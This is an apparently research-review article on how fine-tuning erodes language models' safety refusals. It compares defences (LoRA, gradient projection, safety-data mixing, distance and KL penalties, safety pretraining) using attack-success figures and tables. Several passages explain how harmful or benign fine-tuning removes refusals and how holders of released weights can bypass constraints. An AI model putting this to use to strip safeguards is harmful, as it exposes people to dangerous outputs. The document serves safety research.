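Kim and colleagues measured similarity differently and suggest the opposite, that resemblance to safety data makes a dataset harmless. Orca was the most similar of their three datasets, but it scored only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they consider too low to explain much. Similarity may matter, but neither study gives a provider a reliable way to predict the damage from a new dataset.

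### Low-rank updates

The simplest constraint is one that many developers already use for other reasons. In LoRA, the small added matrices $A$ and $B$ turn a weight matrix $W$ into

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A,$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ a scaling constant. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In the Dolly experiment by Kim and colleagues, LoRA reduced the attack success rate from 15.96% to 3.72%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was 42.8%, compared with 32.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the model answered fewer harmless prompts that resemble attacks (73.3% instead of 80.5%).

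LoRA is not a dependable safeguard, because it limits the rank of the weight change but not its size. Wei and colleagues showed that altering only six ranks was enough to break most refusals. Developers also tend to use higher learning rates with LoRA. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.0002, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct still had an average attack success rate of 20.2% across their seven tasks.

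### Projecting updates away from safety directions

Projection removes the part of each update that would harm refusal. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this with two gradients, $u$ for the new task and $s$ for a set of safety examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves the task makes refusal worse, and the method replaces the task gradient with

$$u' = u - c\,s, \qquad c = \frac{u \cdot s}{s \cdot s}.$$

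Take $u = (3, -1)$ and $s = (0, 2)$. Then $u \cdot s = -2$ and $s \cdot s = 4$, so $c = -0.5$ and the new gradient is $(3, 0)$. The step still improves the task but no longer opposes refusal. If the gradients don't conflict, the task gradient stays as it is. The method then adds a multiple of $s$, so each step also trains refusal.

Kim and colleagues tested A-GEM, an older gradient projection method that enforces the same condition. For Llama-2, it gave the lowest ASR in their comparison on both datasets, but MT-Bench scores fell from 4.46 to 3.81 on Dolly and from 4.98 to 4.16 on Alpaca. With Dolly, it also cut the ASR of Qwen2.5-3B from 63.5% to 2.5% and of Phi-3 from 49.0% to 4.6%. The lower MT-Bench scores are to be expected if refusal shares its sensitive directions with learning in general, as Ponkshe and colleagues argue. Projection also can't prevent all damage, since data with little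 gradient conflict can break refusal too.

Methods like these need a new safety gradient at every step, which adds computation. Others work out the safety directions once. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* describes SafeLoRA, which projects LoRA updates onto a subspace associated with safety training. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) records a model's internal activity on harmful prompts and finds the directions in which that activity hardly varies. It then multiplies every weight update by a fixed matrix $\Pi$ that keeps only those directions,

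$$\Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W\, \Pi,$$

so the update has almost no effect on how the layer responds to the recorded prompts.

A fixed projection may end up protecting the wrong directions, because the sensitive directions depend on the weights and can rotate as the weights move. Suppose there is only one sensitive direction, it has rotated by an angle $\phi$, and all the movement that the projection still allows lies in the plane of that rotation. Damage is quadratic in movement along the sensitive direction, so the allowed movement does $\sin^2\phi$ times the damage of equal movement directly along it. That is 3% for a rotation of 10 degrees, 25% for 30 degrees and 75% for 60 degrees. A fixed projection should therefore work for short, gentle fine-tuning and gradually fail in longer runs. A curved training path alone would not defeat it, since the projection blocks movement in the protected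 directions at every step, whatever causes that movement.

The objection applies less to projections based on internal activity. If the first layer's output on a prompt doesn't change, the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the network. With an exact projection in every layer that training changes, the protection would remain valid for the recorded prompts throughout fine-tuning. In practice the projection is approximate, so small errors accumulate, and the guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that differ from the recorded ones.

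A defence can also protect the wrong direction from the start. In the Qwen3-8B run that Wang and colleagues tracked, the weights drifted towards harmful directions but hardly moved along the direction of safety training. A defence that only blocked movement back along the safety direction would have had almost nothing to remove in that run.

According to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), SafeAnchor combines two methods. It constrains gradients using the Fisher information and adds corrective safety examples, which can repair damage that the constraint misses.

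### Mixing in safety examples

Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data is the oldest of these defences. It is a form of replay, so the loss is again a task term plus $\lambda$ times a term for the refusals. With one refusal for every hundred task examples, $\lambda$ is effectively 0.01.

In one experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, including safety examples as 3% of the Samsum data cut harmful answers from 35.7% to 2.0% and barely changed the quality of the summaries. This was a far bigger improvement than they got from choosing dissimilar refusals in the original safety training.

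But other safety data make models worse. Zhang and colleagues mixed examples from two open safety datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, into seven task datasets at a ratio of 1 to 100. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning, averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests. "Balanced refusals" are refusals spread evenly over types of harmful request, and "DataRx" is their selection method.

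| Safety data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that a safety example helps most when it teaches the model something it lacks. They tested this by sorting harmful prompts from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered. Every prompt had the same one-sentence refusal as its target, so only the prompts differed. In all three models, training on the prompts the model had answered gave a lower attack success rate than training on those it had refused.

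DataRx turns this into a score. It first records the model's internal activity for 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers and averages each group. The refusal score $R$ of an answer is its cosine similarity to the refusal average minus its similarity to the compliance average, averaged over all layers. For a harmful prompt $x$ with a safe reference answer $y_{\text{safe}}$, the method then computes

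$$\mathrm{SAS}(x) = R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}}),$$

where $y_{\text{own}}$ is the model's own answer. If the reference scores 0.30 and the model's answer scores $-0.10$, the gap is 0.40 and the example is valuable. If the model already refuses and scores 0.28, the gap is 0.02. DataRx keeps the examples with the largest gaps.

Safety improved with almost no loss in task performance. For Llama-3 on GSM8K, the attack success rate was 31.0% without safety data, with an accuracy of 66.2%. With random BeaverTails examples, the attack success rate was 67.7% and accuracy was 65.8%. With DataRx, they were 18.7% and 66.5%.

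A simpler explanation for most of the inconsistency is that random mixing may have been harmful fine-tuning by accident. BeaverTails contains unsafe answers as well as safe ones, so a random sample may include some in which the assistant complies. The mixtures had about 70 to 100 safety examples each, and Qi and colleagues had shown that 100 harmful examples can remove most refusals. DataRx chooses only among refusals of harmful requests. The balanced refusals also exclude compliant answers, and they alone give roughly two thirds of the improvement from random BeaverTails to DataRx.

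The gap score helps beyond this filter, especially with BeaverTails. With Aegis, its advantage over balanced refusals is only one to three points, and one run per setting is too few to establish a difference that small. Checking that the safety data consist of refusals is probably more important. More safety data are not always better, since in tests on GSM8K the safer models generally also refused more harmless requests.

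### Penalties on distance

A penalty lets every weight move but makes movement costly. The most direct version adds the squared distance from the safety-trained weights $\theta^*$ to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2.$$

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of this kind lowered the attack success rate by less than two points on Dolly and not at all on Alpaca, and general performance fell on both. This is probably because it penalizes changes in every direction equally, so it discourages harmless changes that the new task needs as much as changes that affect refusal.

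Newer methods penalise changes in the model's internal activity or outputs. *RefusalGuard* (2026) penalises changes in internal activity only along directions associated with refusal. Another approach is to penalise the KL divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities on harmful prompts. This divergence grows fastest in the sensitive directions, so movement along them is penalised most. Training recomputes the divergence at every step, so the penalty can't become outdated as a fixed projection can.

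SAFEHOLD, a defence for hosted fine-tuning services, applies such a penalty to the first token of the answer. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, combine it with a loss on a complete refusal:

$$L = L_{\text{user}} + 0.6\,\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q_i) + 1.0\,L_{\text{refusal}}.$$

The provider chooses eight harmful prompts in advance. For prompt $i$, $q_i$ is the original model's probability distribution over the first token of the reply, and $p_i$ is the current model's. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the average loss per token on the same fixed refusal to all eight prompts. If the probability of opening with "I" rather than "Sure" fell from 0.9 to 0.5 on all eight prompts, the penalty would add about 0.31 to the loss.

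Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models with LoRA on 300 harmful examples for 600 steps, then tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. They also measured performance on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. These are the averages:

| | Original models | Fine-tuned, no defence | Fine-tuned, SAFEHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
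| ASR | 52.0% | 95.1% | 23.1% |
| Programming problems solved | 42.0% | 38.2% | 48.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4.3% | 59.0% | 2.7% |

The best of five rival defences had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 47.4%. Both parts of SAFEHOLD contributed, since the ASR was 71.9% with only the penalty and 43.3% with only the refusal loss. Protecting only the first token was not enough, as the ASR was 61.7% when Tian and colleagues combined the penalty with training on just the first token of the refusal. In a separate test of a model fine-tuned on harmful code, 22 of 32 answers with a refusal probability above 0.9 at the start still turned harmful. Qi and colleagues got much better results by protecting five tokens, but they also kept a weak constraint on the rest of the answer.

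The models with SAFEHOLD were safer than the originals, so the method gave them additional safety training as well as preserving existing refusals.

Other parts of the result are harder to trust. It is strange that undefended models would comply with 95% of harmful requests yet refuse 59% of harmless ones, which may indicate a measurement problem. Eight prompts with a fixed refusal can't teach programming, so the higher HumanEval score probably reflects better-formatted answers. The setting of 1.0 for the refusal loss was the best of three for every model, and the others were often much worse. For DeepSeek-Coder, the average attack success rate was 34.8% at 1.0, but 69.7% at 0.5 and 59.2% at 2.0. A provider could not count on finding such a narrow optimum for a new model. The main experiment used only harmful user data, so it shows that the models kept their programming ability, but not that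 they could learn a useful new task under the constraint.

### Who has to apply the constraint

All of these methods, like the constraint on the first few tokens, work only if whoever runs the fine-tuning cooperates. A company that adapts a model for its own customers has good reason to do so. For benign data, the evidence favours starting with a low learning rate, a warm-up and a small number of checked refusals, since these need few extra resources and usually reduce performance only slightly. Projection gives stronger protection but may make the model worse at its new task.

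Hosted services are the other natural place for these constraints, because the provider can apply them even if the customer doesn't want them. SAFEHOLD assumes this arrangement, with the customer supplying the data and the provider running the training. The provider would also have to limit the customer's choice of training settings. The survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that several kinds of defence fail at some learning rates or numbers of epochs. Customers may well ask for those settings for innocent reasons, since Zhang and colleagues found that higher learning rates often gave better accuracy.

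With released weights, the developer has no such control, and anyone who downloads the model can leave the constraints out.

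## Whether fine-tuning erases refusal or overrides it

The explanations differ on how much of refusal is left after fine-tuning. If the model reverts to what it learned in pretraining, or if new training overwrites the weights that produced refusals, the behaviour is gone and a developer has to teach it again. On the shallow-alignment view, the model may still have most of what it needs to refuse, and fine-tuning has changed only how its answers begin.

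Suppose a model gives every request one score for refusing and one for complying, and does whichever scores higher. Harmful requests score 6 for refusing and 2 for complying, while harmless ones score 1 and 5. If fine-tuning adds 5 to every compliance score, it overrides refusal. The model now complies with harmful requests by 7 to 6, but it still separates the two kinds of request as well as before, and subtracting 5 would bring the refusals back. If fine-tuning instead gives harmful requests the same scores as harmless ones, it erases refusal, and no single correction can restore it without making the model refuse everything.

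### Twenty-five steps on ordinary data

The most direct study of this question is by Guo and colleagues, who gave extra safety training to two copies each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on 256 examples and the other on 10,000. On Qi and colleagues' 330 prompts, all four copies had an attack success rate of 0%, compared with 6.2% for the original Llama model and 7.3% for the original Qwen model. The researchers then fine-tuned the copies for five epochs on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. With batches of 20, five epochs on 100 examples take 25 gradient steps.

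They compared ordinary training of all the weights with LoRA and with a sharpness-aware method called ASAM. At each step, ASAM moves the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The table shows the Alpaca results as percentages. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, on which guessing scores 25%.

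| Model, safety examples | Method | ASR, 100 | ASR, 5,000 | MMLU, before | MMLU, 100 | MMLU, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 256 | All weights | 85.7 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama, 256 | LoRA | 24.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama, 256 | ASAM | 77.6 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 56.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama, 10,000 | All weights | 59.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama, 10,000 | LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
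| Llama, 10,000 | ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 35.8 |
| Qwen, 256 | All weights | 72.4 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen, 256 | LoRA | 0.1 | 21.2 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| Qwen, 256 | ASAM | 18.7 | 52.1 | 74.0 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | All weights | 67.5 | 57.6 | 73.7 | 68.7 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | LoRA | 2.5 | 16.7 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | ASAM | 24.5 | 34.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 62.8 |

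Forty times as much safety data helped Llama considerably but made little difference to Qwen. LoRA gave the best protection throughout, though this protection weakened as the fine-tuning data grew. ASAM helped Qwen much more than Llama at 100 examples. It flattens the loss on Alpaca, so it doesn't protect refusals directly. A Llama model that learned to refuse through preference training did no better, with an attack success rate of 67.0% after 100 examples.

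Choosing examples that conflict little with refusal helped only partly. When Llama was fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, by two different measures, its attack success rate still reached between 52.7% and 70.6%. Guo and colleagues call this comparable to the damage from random examples, which understates the benefit. For the copy with 256 safety examples, the rate was 54.2% or 61.8% with low-conflict data, depending on the measure, and 83.0% with random data. But a model that complies with more than half of harmful requests has still lost its safety training for practical purposes.

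### Reading the layers

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and after the last layer the model converts this state into a score for every possible next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the conversion early, after each layer in turn, to see which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Guo and colleagues chose a set $R$ of tokens that open refusals and a set $C$ that open compliant answers, and computed the margin

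$$m_\ell(x) = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(x)_t - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(x)_t,$$

where $z_\ell(x)_t$ is the score of token $t$ after layer $\ell$ for a harmful prompt $x$. A positive margin means that refusal is ahead.

In the Llama copy with 10,000 safety examples, the refusal score rose through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it. This looks like the first case in the example above, where refusal is still present but outscored.

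The surviving signal may not come from safety training, however. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) compared chat models with their pretrained versions. The hidden-state direction associated with refusal in the chat model already responded to harmful prompts, and not to harmless ones, in the pretrained version, even though that version does not refuse harmful prompts. In that case, safety training would teach the model to refuse using a distinction it already made. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that post-training changes this direction, and that the pretrained direction transfers only to a limited extent to the post-trained model. Running the logit lens on the pretrained Llama would show how much of the surviving signal safety training added.

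The logit lens only observes, so Guo and colleagues also intervened. They ran the same harmful prompt through the safe model and the fine-tuned one, then replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state after one layer, at the position where the reply begins, with the safe model's. The effect of this patch is the share of the lost margin that it restores:

$$\mathrm{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m_{\text{tuned}}}{m_{\text{safe}} - m_{\text{tuned}}}.$$

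If the safe model's margin is 4, the fine-tuned model's is −2 and the patched model's is 1, patching has restored 3 of the 6 points lost, so the effect is 0.5. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. The reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the safe one, made the safe model's margin negative.

Guo and colleagues conclude that computation in the final layer is the dominant cause of the change. The 96.9% figure is weak support for this, because only a normalisation and the conversion into scores come after the final layer. A model that receives another model's final state will therefore give nearly the same first-token scores as that model, wherever in the network the two began to differ. The weaker effect of patches at earlier layers is more informative, and suggests that the later layers of the fine-tuned model can produce compliance even from a hidden state taken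 from the model before fine-tuning. This is still not conclusive, because the patch covers one position and later layers also read the rest of the prompt, where the hidden states still come from the fine-tuned model.

Their other evidence pointing to the last layers is the Fisher information for refusals. After training on 100 benign examples, its largest eigenvalue in one block of the last layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for a model trained on science questions.

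This sharpening may be a result of the model refusing less, rather than the cause, as Guo and colleagues treat it. They measured it on fixed refusals instead of the model's own answers, so in the earlier one-weight example the measure is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the refusal. If $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.67, the measure rises about elevenfold simply because the model has become less likely to refuse.

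### Bringing refusals back

The easiest way to find out whether refusal survives fine-tuning is to try to restore it. In both model families, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Exam scores mostly changed little during the repair. The main exception was a set of yes-or-no reading questions, on which the fully fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models lost 10.6 and 13.0 points when repaired with 10,000 safety examples. None of these tests would show whether the repaired models had also started to refuse harmless requests, and refusing everything is the easiest way to reach an ASR of 0%.

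Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without any training by making each answer start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the fine-tuned Llama models, this lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% with 10,000. They infer that the representations behind refusal are intact, since a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety. But Qi and colleagues got a similar result from pretrained models with no safety training, so the ability to continue a refusal doesn't show that safety training survived. The gap between 34.9% and 2.1% is better evidence. The two models had the same fine-tuning but different safety training, so some effect of the larger safety set evidently survived.

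A single example can be enough to restore refusal. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful examples, then trained them for ten epochs on one refusal that an algorithm had picked from 256 candidates. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at each stage.

| Model | Before | 100 harmful examples | Then one refusal | 1,000 harmful examples | Then one refusal |
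|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

Mistral and Qwen both returned to slightly below their own starting levels and stopped there. If one example had taught refusal from scratch, there would be no obvious reason for each model's old weaknesses to return. This favours the view that fine-tuning overrides refusal rather than erasing it, although differences in what the models learned about harm in pretraining could produce the same pattern.

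A general refusal lowered a Llama-2 model's attack success rate from 95.2% to 0.0%, but a refusal of a request for malware lowered it only to 16.4%. The correction can also be too strong. When Jiawen Zhang and colleagues added a scaled safety update directly to the weights, the model began to refuse harmless requests once the scale exceeded about 1.2. In the two-score example, subtracting 10 instead of 5 from the compliance score would have the same effect, because harmless requests would then score 1 for refusal and 0 for compliance.

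*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the best demonstration that a skill can be intact when it seems lost. The researchers first repeated the safety result. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten identity-changing examples reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals then raised them to about 99%. But refusing is one general behaviour, and the ten refusals might simply have taught it again. The researchers therefore tested factual knowledge, which a model can't guess.

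"Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models" describes a small model that was trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught to answer questions about them, and then taught to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The model was then retrained on half of the old questions and tested on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% early in the new training and was still 96% at its end. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so the model must have kept them.

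For refusal, the equivalent control is a pretrained model that never had safety training. If this model needed many more than ten refusals to reach the same attack success rate, the fine-tuned model must have retained something from its safety training. Plantinga and colleagues used this design for forgotten languages and found a small but real saving of 14%. The published recovery results for refusal lack such a baseline, so they show that restoring refusal takes little training, but not how much of the saving comes from the earlier safety training.

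### A push shared by every prompt

Training on ordinary data can hide a behaviour without destroying it, and Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in detail why this happens for facts in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They pretrained a model on two sets of biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new biographies whose answers resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly.

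In their simplified model, every input has a part in common with all the others, of strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a part of its own. The hidden state $h$ of each old fact then moves, to a first approximation, at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient on the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together and the differences between them survive. In this model, removing the shift restored recall almost entirely. Changes specific to each fact are slower, but they accumulate, and they cause the lasting loss.

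Refusal seems to meet similar conditions, though this is an extrapolation. Chat prompts share a format, and the answers in Alpaca nearly always comply, so the average error should push every prompt towards compliance. This shared push corresponds to the constant 5 in the two-score example. If slow erosion had begun by 5,000 examples, the idea would also explain why Guo and colleagues used more refusals for the repair then than after 100 examples. However, they don't report whether ten refusals would still have worked. Unlike the facts, refusals did not clearly return on their own as fine-tuning continued.

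Earlier work on what safety training changes inside a model is consistent with this. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language in which some combinations of task and object counted as unsafe, and checked their main findings on Llama models. Safety training made a small change $\Delta W$ to the weights that acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones, so the two formed separate clusters in the hidden state. Scaling up this change, by using $W + a\,\Delta W$ with $a$ above 1, strengthened refusal further.

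The result comes from a study of how cleverly worded prompts get past refusal, but it also has a consequence for fine-tuning. A gradient update changes how a weight matrix responds only along the directions that the training inputs activate. If harmless prompts hardly activate the directions that $\Delta W$ responds to, training on them should hardly change that matrix's response along those directions. The model could then still detect harmful requests, while other changes outweighed the effect of that detection on its answer.

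In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) use measurements of loss to argue that refusal survives fine-tuning. They measured the loss on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning three models on Dolly. The losses before and after had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 for other kinds of text. They also moved the weights of a Llama model in small steps along two directions and mapped how the loss curved. Fine-tuning changed this curvature pattern by 1.5% for harmful content and 20.4% for general instructions.

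These measures are probably weak evidence about refusal. After fine-tuning with LoRA, Llama-3.1's correlation was 0.995, yet its rate of harmful responses had risen from 1.4% to 25.5%. The correlation therefore does not track the decision to refuse. A correlation is also unaffected by any change that shifts all examples equally, so it could not detect a uniform shift towards compliance.

Their repair method is more informative. It raises the loss on harmful content while protecting the task, with the update

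$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{task}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}.$$

Here $H_{\text{task}}$ is the curvature of the task loss. If the gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the curvature is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the update is $(0.01, 1)$, so the weights move mainly in the second direction, to which the task loss is less sensitive. In models fine-tuned with LoRA, the method cut harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama-3.1 and from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5. In models with all their weights fine-tuned, safety recovered only partially, with harmful responses falling from 42.0% to 10.5% for Llama-3.1 and from 52.0% to 22.5% for Llama-2. This may be because the method never trains on a refusal.

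A model can recover its refusals and still be less safe than it was originally. When Bach and colleagues supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the repaired Llama-3.1 continued it in 63.0% of cases even after LoRA, compared with 47.4% for the original model and 78.4% for the unrepaired one.

Harmful fine-tuning also seems to change a model's internal representations more than benign fine-tuning does. In five models that Tian and colleagues trained on harmful code, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The internal directions associated with harmfulness rotated by an average of 54.4 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a high-dimensional space would be nearly at right angles, so part of the old representation remained, but much of it had changed. A short benign run is better described as overriding refusal than erasing it. Long or harmful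 fine-tuning probably erases some of it as well, though one refusal can still restore the outward behaviour.

### Refusal compared with other skills

Guo and colleagues also claim that refusal is unusually fragile. They trained models on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on MUSE-News, which tests knowledge of news articles, and then fine-tuned them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's score fell from 90.9 to 77.4 on SciQ and from 46.2 to 39.8 on MUSE-News. Qwen lost 4.7 points on SciQ and 1.5 on MUSE-News. These losses are much smaller than a rise in attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 60% or more.

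Their own MMLU scores weaken the contrast. The Llama copy with 256 safety examples lost 14 points after 100 examples, about a third of its advantage over guessing, and was close to guessing after 5,000. Few developers would accept such damage from a small set of ordinary instructions, which suggests that the fine-tuning recipe was severe. Kim and colleagues had already found that the same learning rate (0.00005) destroys refusals early. With LoRA, the same Llama copy lost nothing on MMLU after 100 examples, and its ASR was 24.5% instead of 85.7%. The headline figure therefore reflects the recipe as much as it reflects refusal.

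Refusal still breaks before exam knowledge does. Qwen's attack success rate reached 72.4% while its MMLU score fell by only 3 points, and Llama's reached 24.5% under LoRA with no loss on MMLU.

But the same change can affect the two tests differently. Raising the model's scores for all four options of a multiple-choice question equally leaves its accuracy unchanged, whereas refusal depends on which of two openings is more likely, and ordinary instruction data favour the compliant one. A fairer comparison would use another habit of answering that the model had learned from equally few examples. The biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes close. In it, the habit of answering questions about the first group of people collapsed within 150 steps. They also saw Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on some tasks drop, occasionally to zero, as it learned others in sequence, and then rebound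 with further training. Habits of answering may be fragile in general, and people may notice this with refusal because losing it is dangerous.

### Who benefits from easy recovery

A well-intentioned developer who has adapted a model to a new task can restore its refusals with a short training run, then test it on both harmful and harmless requests. Jiawen Zhang and colleagues did this for Llama-2 in about 0.02 GPU hours, and the model's score on its new task did not change. They designed the method for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider can repair every customer's model before releasing it, including models trained on harmful data.

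An attacker who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals will skip the repair. If the model was repaired before the attacker got it, a few more steps of harmful fine-tuning should break it again, because the repair is only a short piece of safety training. The attacker also doesn't care whether the model still represents a request as harmful, as long as it answers.

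## Whether starting safety training earlier makes it last

Restoring refusals after fine-tuning only helps if whoever did the fine-tuning bothers to do it. It would be better if refusals survived fine-tuning, and the timing view suggests a way to achieve that. Feng and colleagues found that models forgot less about music if they had already seen some of the music data in pretraining. If refusal works the same way, developers should start teaching it during pretraining. Researchers have tested this since 2025 and found that early safety data often help, but it is much less clear that the timing is the reason.

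### Safety data in pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They scored the web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), then used the harmful ones to make four kinds of safety data:

- Rewritten text. For documents with scores of 1 to 3, a language model wrote new versions that keep the facts but explain why the subject is sensitive. A page about postcards of a lynching in 1920, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child.
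- Refusal dialogues. Documents with scores of 4 and 5 became conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and gives a reason.
- Moral education. The refusal dialogues, in turn, became articles like those on educational websites.
- Tagged documents. A special marker appears at random places in harmful documents and never in safe ones, so the model learns to expect it near harmful text.

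The marker also allows a different way of generating answers, called SafeBeam, which extends several candidate answers at once. At each step, it discards the half with the highest predicted probability of continuing with the marker, then keeps the most probable of the rest. If four candidates have marker probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are otherwise the most probable answers.

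All the models then went through the same post-training, which included refusals, and afterwards they complied with almost no harmful requests. They differed only after fine-tuning on GSM8K math problems. Each row from the third on adds one kind of safety data to the row above.

| Pretraining data | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
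| + rewritten text | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + tags (full method) | 8.4% |

Feng and colleagues had seen the same delayed difference with music. The total improvement of 30 points is too large to be noise, but some of the single steps could be noise, since Fraser and colleagues saw gaps of up to nine points from changing only the random seed.

The last step may be due in large part to SafeBeam. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tags are much less effective without it. SafeBeam is applied when the model runs and isn't built into the weights, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out.

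Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tags only in post-training, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was about 30% instead of about 8%. They conclude that the tags must be present from the start. But the model with early tags was also trained on far more tagged text, and probably on the other safety data too, since its attack success rate matches that of the full method.

The same problem affects the main result, because moving safety data into pretraining changes three things at once. The model trains on the data earlier. It also trains on much more safety data, since the rewritten text alone exceeds 100 billion tokens, more than twice the size of Olmo 3's entire post-training data. The data also covers a wider variety of contexts, including articles, lectures and dialogues on many subjects, while post-training mostly shows refusals in chats. Any of these changes could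 make refusals last, but only the first would support the view that starting safety training earlier makes it last.

### Changing the starting point

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced the same safety data. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, adding the safety data from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Models trained only on safe text until the safety data was added, or throughout if it never was.

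Before any fine-tuning, the models that started safety training at 20% or 60% were the safest under ordinary decoding, which here means sampling each token from the ten most probable. This held both right after pretraining and after post-training. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best, presumably because the model then had the most time to learn what the marker means. Sam and colleagues suggest that under ordinary decoding, a model benefits from learning the basics of language before training on the safety data. If so, starting earlier does not always make a model safer at release.

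The results after fine-tuning on GSM8K are the relevant ones for how long safety lasts, but Sam and colleagues describe them inconsistently. Under ordinary decoding, the best time to start safety training is between 20% and 60% in the abstract, about 20% in the main text, and 0% or 20% in the caption of the figure that plots these results. The caption describes the measurements most directly. If it is right, safety lasted best in the models that started safety training early, as the timing view predicts.

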